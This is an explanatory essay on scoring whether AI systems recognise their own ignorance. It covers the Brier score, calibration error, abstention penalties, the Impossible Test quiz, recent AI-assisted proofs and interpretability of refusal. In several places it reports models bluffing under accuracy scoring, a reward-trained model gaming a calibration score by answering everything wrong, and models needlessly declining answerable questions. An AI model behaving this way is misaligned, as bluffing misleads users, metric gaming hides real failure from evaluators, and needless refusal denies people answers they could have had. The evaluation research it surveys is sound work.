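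With a cutoff of 50%, B has 60% coverage and 90% accuracy on the questions it answers. A answers either everything or nothing at any cutoff, so no cutoff helps it. If A skipped 40 questions at random to match B's coverage, it would still make about 24 mistakes on the rest, compared with B's 6.

Varying the cutoff traces a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on answered questions against coverage. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe choosing a point on it either by setting the highest tolerable error rate and maximizing coverage, or by setting the coverage and minimizing errors. If the limit is a 10% error rate, B can answer 60 questions, but no coverage above zero reliably keeps A within the limit.

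### The Brier score

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and reporting 50% on everything always gives 0.25. A's score is hardly an improvement on that:

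$$0.60 \times (0.6-1)^2 + 0.40 \times (0.6-0)^2 = 0.24$$

B's 60 confident answers contribute 0.054 and its 40 doubtful ones contribute 0.051, so its score is 0.105.

A system cannot improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the system reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

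To see where the difference between A and B comes from, group the answers by confidence. Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers at confidence $p_k$, of which a share $\bar{y}_k$ are right, and $\bar{y}$ is the share right overall. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}}$$

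Murphy called the miscalibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a low value is good, and he called the discrimination term "resolution". The uncertainty term depends only on how many answers are right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both systems. Miscalibration is zero for both. Discrimination is zero for A and 0.135 for B, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score, not only squared error, has terms for calibration and discrimination.

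A third system, C, also gets 60 questions right, but it is more confident on the questions it gets wrong more often. It reports 55% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 of them right, and it reports 65% on the other 50 and gets only 25 right. Its Brier score is 0.2525, worse than if it had reported 50% throughout. Someone with the answer key could partly fix this by changing every 55% to 70% and every 65% to 50%. C would then be perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.23. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that, in general, statistical correction can always fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. Relabelling could not turn A into B, because A reports the same confidence for all its answers, right and wrong.

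Discrimination is therefore better evidence than calibration that a system meets the ignorance criterion. An outsider can calibrate the system's confidence afterwards, but the information that separates likely successes from likely failures must already be in its output.

### Expected calibration error

Papers on language models often report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead, which leaves out discrimination altogether. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

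$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\right|$$

A and B both have an ECE of zero. C's ECE depends on the choice of bins. With ten equal bins, its 55% and 65% answers fall into different bins, each with a 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE is 0.15. With four equal bins, all its answers fall into the bin from 50% to 75%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 60%. Its ECE is then zero, even though C is right less often on the answers it is more confident about.

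Very narrow bins cause the opposite error. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each answer a slightly different confidence near 70%, and every bin holds a single answer, the gap is about 0.3 for each right answer and about 0.7 for each wrong one. The ECE is then around 0.42, even though the system is perfectly calibrated. Two papers can therefore publish different ECE values for the same answers, so a value means little unless the bins are also reported.

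Murphy's terms have a similar weakness. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that they require rounded forecasts and give biased estimates, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that terms computed from a sample overstate how much recalibration would improve the forecasts. The Brier score as a whole needs no bins, so it is safer to report as the main result.

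### When answering pays

The Brier score and the ECE both need a stated confidence, so they measure the report. To score the action of answering or declining, a test can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty $L$ for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that some examinations for people work or have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose setting the penalty from a chosen threshold $t$:

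$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

If the system's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ exceeds $t$. Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays when confidence is above the threshold and not otherwise. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which contradicts its own formula and would put the break-even point at 67%.)

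At that threshold, A abstains on every question and scores 0. B answers the 60 questions it is confident about, gains 54 points, loses 18 and scores 36. If either system answered every question, it would score −60. The table gives the scores out of 100 at four thresholds, assuming A and B follow the rule.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | A | B | Answers everything, 60 right | Always abstains |
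|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 36 | −60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −300 | 0 |

The first row is plain accuracy, under which a guess can raise the score but never lower it. For this reason, accuracy does not distinguish A from B, and Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy also trains models to bluff. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing results at all thresholds, to show how heavily errors must be penalized before a system is no longer worth consulting. A reaches that point at a threshold of 0.6 and B at 0.9.

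The same rule appears in other units. In the journal version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. At 0.75, B then scores 84 and A scores 75. The incentives are identical, but 75 out of 100 looks respectable for a system that has answered nothing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives a formula that removes the illusion. On this scale, the gain per question over always abstaining is

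$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy on answered questions} - t)$$

For B this is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.75) = 0.09, or 9 points per 100 questions. Dividing by $1-t$ converts this to the penalty scale and again gives 36 points.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses another version, with $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is $p-t$. This version is linked to the Brier score, as Moon also notes. If a system answers exactly when its stated confidence exceeds $t$, its average score per question over all thresholds from 0 to 1 equals (accuracy − Brier) / 2, which is 0.18 for A and 0.2475 for B. When accuracy is equal, the Brier score therefore compares systems across all penalties for error rather than at the one penalty set by a single threshold.

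### Chow's reject option

The threshold rule dates from the 1950s, when the engineer C. K. Chow was working on machines that read printed characters, which wear and smudging can make illegible. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) allowed the machine to reject a character instead of guessing, and looked for the system that minimised expected cost, or minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other under the best rule.

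In its penalty form, a right answer has a penalty of 0, an error 1 and a rejection $a$. Answering has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the machine should answer only if $1-p < a$, or equivalently $p > 1-a$. A threshold of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a rejection penalty of 0.25. With that penalty, A's 100 rejections total 25, while B's 6 errors and 40 rejections total 16, the same 9-point difference as before.

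Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are right, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors. For example, System C follows the rule with a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 1.5. It answers the 50 questions on which it reports 65% confidence, gets half of them wrong and loses 12.5 points. It declines the other 50, on which it would have gained 12.5 points.

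A poor score can thus come from poor confidence estimates or from failure to act on good ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* similarly points out that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success. Moon distinguishes three ways a system can fail. It may not have abstention available as a reply, it may lack a usable estimate of its chance of being right, or it may not compare that estimate with the threshold. One check doesn't require access to the estimate. A system whose beliefs stay fixed should never decline a question at a threshold of 0.5 and then answer it at 0.9, where the penalty for an error is nine times as large.

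### Two systems that defeat naive measures

A system that always abstains has a hallucination rate of zero, and its accuracy on answered questions is undefined because it has answered none. Under the threshold rule it scores 0 at every threshold. That can be a winning score, since the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 all scored below 0 at penalties of 3 and 9. This ranking is reasonable if errors really are that harmful, because saying nothing is then better than bluffing. But a system that has no idea gets the same 0 as A, which knows the answers to 60 questions but cannot tell which ones.

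A system that always abstains gets full marks on a test made up entirely of questions that call for abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes such a test, with 100 questions and no supporting evidence for any of them, so the share scored "correct" is by construction the share declined. The paper acknowledges this and also includes a mixed test, in which two of the three models declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, a problem the 100-question test could not have detected.

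The other problem case is a system that, like A, always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. Its ECE is zero at any number of bins, yet it doesn't need to monitor itself, because a technician who knew its past results could attach "60% confident" to every reply. A low ECE alone is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge.

Comparing the Brier scores of A and B shows A's lack of discrimination, but only because the two are equally accurate. A system that got 95% of its answers right and always reported 95% confidence would score 0.0475, better than B's 0.105, despite having no discrimination. One remedy is to compare each system's Brier score with its own uncertainty term, which is the score it would have got by always reporting its average accuracy.

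A language model can get a good Brier score by answering every question wrong and reporting almost no confidence in its answers. For a weather forecaster, the weather determines the score's uncertainty term, but a language model chooses its own answers, and the term falls to zero if they are all wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this outcome in a model trained with logarithmic loss, another proper score, as the reward. The trained model got nothing right and had an ECE of 0.005 and a Brier score that rounded to zero, while the base model had 9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.51. Neither measure means much unless accuracy is reported with it.

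### What a sound test contains

A test rewards abstaining if all its questions are unanswerable, and rewards guessing if all are answerable and it is scored on accuracy. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends using roughly equal numbers of each and choosing unanswerable questions that tempt the model to invent something, such as those with a false premise. On such a test, a system that always abstains or never abstains can get at most about half the questions right.

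hamel.dev's marking scheme requires the system to answer every answerable question, so it penalises the system for declining one whose answer it doesn't know. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of abstention. Some questions have no answer for anybody, or none without a tool, such as the current time in a town for a model without a clock. Others have an answer that this particular model doesn't know. A model could learn to recognise the first kind from the wording alone, so the second kind is the better test of whether it can detect its own ignorance. Since nobody can label the second kind in advance for every model, the threshold rule is a better way to score them than a fixed list of questions to decline.

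Unanswerable questions still belong in the test, because calibration on one set of questions does not guarantee calibration on another. Suppose B also faces 50 unanswerable questions and invents answers to 20 of them with its usual 90% confidence. At a threshold of 0.75 it loses 60 points, and its total falls from 36 to −24. Only 54 of its 80 confident answers are now right, or 67.5%. Moon found a real case of such a shift when a correction fitted on one collection of trivia questions was applied to another. At a threshold of 0.75, the corrected models scored worse than if they had always abstained. When the two collections were swapped, the correction only made the models cautious.

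Test designers must also decide whether to tell the system how errors are scored. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial products that look up documents before they answer, using a penalty of 4, which makes 80% the break-even point. It withheld the penalty from the products to measure how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty in the question, because a system cannot adjust to a penalty it has not been given. A product might fail the hidden version simply because its makers had a lower threshold in mind.

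The results should include coverage as well as accuracy on answered questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives the example of two models with 85% accuracy, one of which abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. Out of 100 questions, the first gets about 81 right and 14 wrong, and the second gets 51 right and 9 wrong. Which is preferable depends on how harmful an error would be. The paper also recommends reporting abstention rates for each type of problem, since a model might abstain on impossible questions and easy ones about equally often.

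Even coverage depends on what counts as an abstention. "I'm not certain, but possibly 1974" could be scored as an answer or an abstention. Moon compared two methods of counting abstentions, a language-model grader that assessed whole replies and a simple rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of the replies as abstentions and the rule counted 1%.

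## A test that counts only "I don't know" as correct

A multiple-choice quiz avoids having to decide what counts as an abstention, because "I don't know" can be one of the options. In November 2024 Noever and McKee, of the American company PeopleTec, built such a quiz from 675 problems that nobody had solved, so any answer other than "I don't know" had to be wrong. Their paper, *The Impossible Test*, is the most direct attempt so far to turn the ignorance criterion into a quiz for AGI. However, its scores are hard to interpret, and mathematicians have since solved some of the problems with the help of AI, which makes part of the answer key out of date.

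### Building the quiz

The problems come from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems, which cover mathematics, physics and medicine but also undeciphered writing systems, paradoxes and hypothetical technologies. Noever and McKee sorted the problems into 49 categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o, rewrite each problem as a challenge for a graduate student. They tried to make the wording precise but accepted some outliers, including subjective tasks such as creating a new colour that calms people.

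Language models also wrote the wrong options, in two ways. For one version of the quiz, the model received a list of fourteen types of wrong option, such as common misconceptions, logical errors and answers that nearly fit. It wrote three options of different types, and a program inserted "I don't know" among them at random. For the other version, the model played an expert in the field and produced five options, including "I do not know". The wrong options were supposed to be convincing but definitely incorrect.

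Each model saw one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, and earned a point only for picking "I don't know". The paper lists twelve open models, all small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, but gives scores for only three of them. The other nine scores it reports are for closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 20% with five. Noever and McKee do not separate the scores by version, so the table compares each score with both figures.

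| Model (2024 or earlier) | Score | Points above or below chance, four options | Points above or below chance, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.64% | +43.6 | +48.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.64% | +43.6 | +48.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.43% | +37.4 | +42.4 |
| GPT-4 | 37.00% | +12.0 | +17.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.98% | +12.0 | +17.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.69% | +7.7 | +12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.14% | +4.1 | +9.1 |
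| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.66% | +2.7 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.80% | +1.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.10% | −1.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 18.05% | −7.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.70% | −22.3 | −17.3 |

### What the scores could mean

Over 675 questions, a random guesser's score would typically differ from chance by less than two percentage points. If each question had four options, the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are therefore hard to distinguish from random guessing, and Claude 3 Haiku's is not much further from chance. Only the top three models chose "I don't know" on more than half of the questions.

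GPT-3.5 Turbo picked "I don't know" on only about one question in 37, which is too rare for guessing, so it must have been avoiding that option. Noever and McKee attribute this kind of behaviour to training that makes models eager to please. Their printed examples suggest that a low score may instead reflect a model's beliefs about how examinations work more than its beliefs about the problem. The paper shows a model's reasoning on four questions, and on three of them the model rejects "I don't know" on the grounds that it is not an answer. On one of these it also calls the option "an admission of ignorance", apparently as a further objection. Many students would do the same, since a multiple-choice examination normally has a right answer among its options, and none of the printed questions mentions that declining to answer might earn the point.

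The scores also don't follow size or general ability very closely. The paper says that smaller models struggle to admit ignorance, yet Mistral 7B nearly tied with GPT-4 and beat GPT-4o by almost 14 points. It also considers whether stronger models are easier to trick because they follow instructions more readily. The decline from GPT-4 to GPT-4o fits this idea, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest OpenAI model in the table, did far worse than either. Claude 3 Opus beat Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, by 35 points. A single explanation is unlikely to cover all twelve models, which come from six developers that mostly do not disclose their training methods.

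### Reaching the right answer by elimination

A model can score highly without recognising that a problem is unsolved. Question 595 asks the model to develop quantum memory for secure data storage. The first three options are that quantum memory relies solely on superposition, that ordinary encryption should be used, and that the work requires classical mechanics instead of quantum principles. According to the paper, Claude 3.5 conceded that the device is still a grand challenge. But in the printed reasoning, the model finds a mistake in each of these options and picks "I don't know" because it is the only one left, without ever mentioning that the problem is unsolved. The same reasoning would apply if quantum memory had been on sale for years, provided that the other three options were still wrong.

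This weakness follows from the instructions for the wrong options. If those options are definitely incorrect, a well-informed model can rule them out, and "I don't know" then means "none of the above". The quiz therefore tests whether the model can spot errors in text that another model wrote.

Question 302 also shows that a model can lose a point for reasons unrelated to admitting ignorance. It concerns Legendre's conjecture, which holds that there is always at least one prime number between two consecutive square numbers. Nobody had proved it in 2024, but nobody needs a proof to reject the wrong options. One is that there are never any primes between consecutive squares, although 5 and 7 lie between 4 and 9. Another lists 24 as a prime. The third is the confusing claim that perfect squares "include all prime numbers within their range". The model refuted the first two and chose the third.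 Its answer also included the false statement that all perfect squares except 1 are even, although 9 and 25 are odd. It lost the point through bad arithmetic and careless reading, and a more careful model could have earned it without being any more likely to admit ignorance. An option stating that the conjecture is true would have been a better test, since a model that picked it would have been claiming knowledge that nobody had. But the test's designers could not call that option definitely incorrect, because the conjecture may well be true.

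Some items are not questions. Question 662 reads "Construct a muon collider for high-energy physics research." Muons are heavier relatives of electrons, and physicists have long wanted to collide beams of them. A sensible reply would explain how far the designs have got, or point out that a language model cannot build anything. "I don't know" hardly fits the request, but it is the only option that counts as correct. The model picked a statement about the importance of quantum entanglement, which is no better as a reply and is also wrong about the physics. According to the paper's abstract, models did worse on inventions than on philosophy and psychology. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because "I don't know" is a more natural reply to a question about free will than to an instruction to build a collider.

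The test also draws on Wikipedia's list of undecidable problems. A problem is undecidable if mathematicians have proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. A model that reports this result would answer more accurately than one that says "I don't know". Noever and McKee intend the correct answer to be either that humans do not know or that a solution is currently impossible, but the printed option covers only the first.

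### No questions with known answers

None of the 675 questions has a known answer, so a model that always chose "I don't know" would get a perfect score. Actual scores are also ambiguous without a comparison to solved problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I don't know" on about 69% of the unsolved problems. If it chose that option on only 5% of solved problems of similar difficulty, that would show it can largely tell the two kinds apart. A rate of 65% would mean that it chooses the option often whether or not a problem has been solved.

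Suitable controls are easy to find, at least in mathematics. Legendre's conjecture could be paired with Bertrand's postulate, which states that there is always a prime between any number greater than 1 and its double. The two look alike, but mathematicians proved Bertrand's postulate in the nineteenth century. A model would have to know which one has a proof, because it could not tell from the wording.

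Even with such controls, the quiz would mostly test whether a model remembers that a problem is famously unsolved. A model that was trained on Wikipedia's list can recall that Legendre's conjecture is unproven in the same way it recalls the capital of France. This is knowledge about the world, and it is less clear that it is also knowledge about the model itself.

### The claim about difficulty

Noever and McKee report that models admitted ignorance more readily on harder problems. Their abstract cites GPT-4, which did so on 35.8% of more challenging questions and 20.0% of simpler ones. They suggest that models speculate more when a problem looks tractable. This is plausible, since a model is likely to try answering a problem that resembles homework, but the full data are much less clear-cut than these two figures.

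The chart behind the claim sorts the questions by a difficulty label that GPT-4o assigned while rewriting them. From the easiest label to the hardest, GPT-4's scores are:

- Low: 20.0%
- Medium: 5.5%
- High: 13.9%
- Very High: 14.3%
- Hard: 22.7%
- Very Hard: 35.8%
- Extreme: 23.2%
- Unsolved: 23.1%

Scores rise from "Medium" to "Very Hard", but the easiest group scores higher than the next three, and the top two difficulty groups score well below "Very Hard". The abstract compares the highest-scoring group with the group that has the lowest difficulty label, a gap of 16 points. The gap between "Extreme" and "Low" is only 3 points. The labels are also odd, since it is not obvious that "Hard" should rank above "Very High", and "Unsolved" describes every question in the quiz. The paper does not report any check of the ratings against human judgments of difficulty.

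The chart also conflicts with GPT-4's reported overall score. An overall score is a weighted average of the group scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. GPT-4's highest group score is 35.8%, yet the paper gives its overall score as 37.00%. The chart may come from a different run, a different version of the quiz, or even a different model, since GPT-4o's overall score of 23.10% would fit these groups. Seven of the eight groups also score below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a pattern in scores this low is weak evidence about when a model admits ignorance.

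### When the answer key expires

"I don't know" is the right answer only as long as nobody knows. Noever and McKee call an admission of ignorance the only correct answer "for now", and point out that people in the 1920s might have thought quantum behaviour impossible to describe, when it was only impossible at the time. They say that tests like theirs still face challenges, including checking that a problem is really insoluble and distinguishing general intelligence from sophisticated pattern matching. They also write that an eager-to-please machine is bound to fail their quiz by design.

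The hope that a machine would one day solve such problems partly inspired their project. As a precedent, they cite the prediction of protein structures, which shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But the test counts only "I don't know" as correct, so a machine that proved Legendre's conjecture would still have to pick that answer to get the point.

By late November 2026 this was no longer a remote possibility. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that people had solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems with AI since September. Several of the best known are standard entries on the Wikipedia lists the quiz came from.

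One is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns how prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The check guarantees only that the code proves the statement written in it, so someone also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day after the announcement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled,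 and a second, independently written checker also found no errors.

Nobody has yet read the whole argument. Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the parts that Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the proof relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. These gaps concern the explanation, and little doubt seems to remain that the hypothesis is true.

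The Navier–Stokes problem, a less clear-cut case, is to determine whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with the speed becoming infinite. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that they can, produced by an internal system, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof uses an outside force that pushes the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars each for seven "Millennium" problems including this one and the Riemann hypothesis, responded that the matter had "apparently been settled". Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

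Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge co-wrote the earlier argument that a trustworthy AGI must be able to say "I don't know". In October, a team he led found that OpenAI's Lean code does not match its written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, have since claimed that the equations can break down even without an outside force. They have not released the numerical data for a key step, so others cannot yet fully check this stronger result.

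On 26 October, OpenAI announced further results, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a solution to half of a Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory. The Kakeya conjecture concerns the space a needle needs to turn around, and OpenAI released its proof for experts to study. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied with the Yang–Mills result on 10 November. They had compared the Lean code with the problem, but they do not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not published. The other half of the problem, called the mass gap, is still open. If a quiz item asked for both halves and accepted only "I don't know", its answer key would now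 be partly wrong.

A tester who wanted to update the answer key would need a rule for when a problem counts as solved. The Clay institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Under that rule, "I don't know" would remain the correct answer on the Riemann hypothesis until late 2028 at the earliest. If the tester relied on computer checks instead, that answer would have stopped being correct on 21 November 2026. Philosophical problems have no comparable procedure, and it is hard to imagine who would certify a solution to the problem of consciousness.

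An updated answer key would also have to account for what each model could know. In 2024, "I don't know" and "nobody knows" were both true replies to a question about the Riemann hypothesis. Now a model whose training data ended in June 2026 can honestly reply that it doesn't know, but it is mistaken if it replies that nobody does. A model that can search the web would find the certified proof within seconds and would have to pretend ignorance to score a point on the current quiz. If one of the wrong options in 2024 was that mathematicians had proved the hypothesis, that option would now be correct.

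### Tests that reward a solution

*UQ* (2025) also gives language models unanswered questions, taken from question-and-answer websites, but it looks for actual solutions. Stanford's website for the project lists one about whether a program could check that a set of quantum operations is universal, with the status "Unsolved". Because there is no answer key, a language model judges each attempt before people consider it. Its instructions tell it to reject an answer that "just states that this is an open problem", so a reply that Noever and McKee would mark as correct fails here.

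Both rules suit their purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can extend human knowledge learns little from being told that a question is open, but that answer might reassure someone worried about invented answers. However, the UQ judge has to detect a false solution without knowing the true one. This is difficult except in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can do some of the checking.

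*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids that difficulty by accepting only proofs in Lean, which rejects any step that does not follow, so a bluff cannot succeed. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, he chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

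The research organisation Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 problems. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2, or 3%, and the other four solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets, which do not count towards the score, brought Astra's total to 5. The scores are low partly because solutions must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in the year, the written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

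This benchmark also goes out of date, but its makers planned for that. By 29 October people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records each solution, so that testers can leave out problems solved before a new model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. Noever and McKee's quiz could use the same method, at least for its mathematical questions. Another approach is to use research questions that their authors have solved but not published. In February 2026 a challenge called First Proof set ten such problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all of them. Nobody had to guess when the answers would arrive, because they already existed, but such a set stops being new once the solutions are public.

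None of these tests gives a model credit for knowing when to stop. In Epoch's setup, the software keeps the model working until it has a verified proof or runs out of time or money, so a model that recognised after ten minutes that a problem was hopeless would have no way to stop. All 66 of Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the main run used up their budgets. In the additional runs, Astra failed many more times on problems it never solved, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

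Testers could ask the model for its chance of success before each attempt and score those estimates with the Brier score. This would reward admitting ignorance without penalising a machine for solving the problem, and the answer key would not go out of date, because it would come from the outcome of each attempt. But with only 2 successes in 68, a model that always answered "3%" would get a nearly perfect score of about 0.029. The test would need problems that the model solves perhaps half the time, and very few open problems were like that for most of 2026.

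## How a language model comes to answer or to abstain

Asking a model for its chance of success is useful only if something inside the model tracks that chance. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. "I don't know" is one possible continuation. A model will produce it in response to the right questions only if some internal signal differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and if training has connected that signal to those words.

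### Predicting its own success

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) looked for such a signal in Anthropic's models of the time, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). In one method, the model answered a question, then read its answer and estimated the probability that it was true. The largest model's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones across a mix of trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematical word problems and programming. The estimates improved when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the same question. However, the models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true.

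The other method estimated the chance of a correct answer before the model had proposed one. The researchers had the model attempt each question repeatedly and recorded the share of attempts that were right. They then trained an extra output to predict this share from the question alone. Even when trained only on trivia, this output helped identify which mathematics, programming and story questions the model would get right, but its probabilities for them were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration is the lesser problem, because recalibration can correct the probabilities but cannot improve the output's ability to distinguish questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

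The extra output might only reflect how hard a question is for anyone, which would not be self-knowledge. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. Part of the signal therefore seems specific to the model, though general difficulty may account for much of the rest.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that replacing one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" made models noticeably less accurate and less well calibrated. "I don't know" played much the same role in Noever and McKee's quiz, so the format may have lowered some of those scores.

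### Recognising a name

Researchers can show that the information exists by adding an output to the model and training it, but this doesn't show that a chatbot uses the information when deciding whether to answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined that decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers split the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a particular topic. They traced how features strengthen or weaken one another, then suppressed or injected some to see whether the output changed as expected.

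"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes circuits that distinguish familiar people and things from unfamiliar ones, and so determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. The model declines by default. When it recognises a name, "known entity" features suppress that default and it answers. The model therefore doesn't need to detect that it knows nothing about an unfamiliar person, because it declines unless it recognises the name.

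IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that the override is sometimes wrong. If someone asks for the title of a moderately famous chemist's first paper, the chemist's name may be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model has never learned the title. The model then makes up a title that sounds like chemistry. Familiarity with a subject is a reasonable guide to whether the model has the answer, but it fails when the person is well known and the requested detail is obscure.

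This explanation is based on one model. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a digest of AI research, the method gives satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. Other hallucinations may have other causes.

### Answering despite the signal

A model can also answer even when it has usable information that it is likely to be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites several studies that detect hallucinations using only the model's internal state, its token probabilities or its replies to further questions. Sometimes repeated answers are enough to reveal guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The different answers were a fairly clear sign of guessing, but the model had no access to its other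 attempts.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in the 2026 version of their paper. Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first without mentioning how answers would be scored, and then with a note that abstaining would earn half a point, so that guessing would help only above 50% confidence. On the equivalent scale, where an error loses one point, GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18 per 100 questions and that of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 2 to 22. Neither model had any extra training between the two rounds. Evidently, both had by default been answering many questions that they could have identified as likely errors.

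By default, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions. When instructed that only right answers would earn credit, it answered 46 out of 100 correctly, up from 37, so it had probably been declining some questions it could answer.

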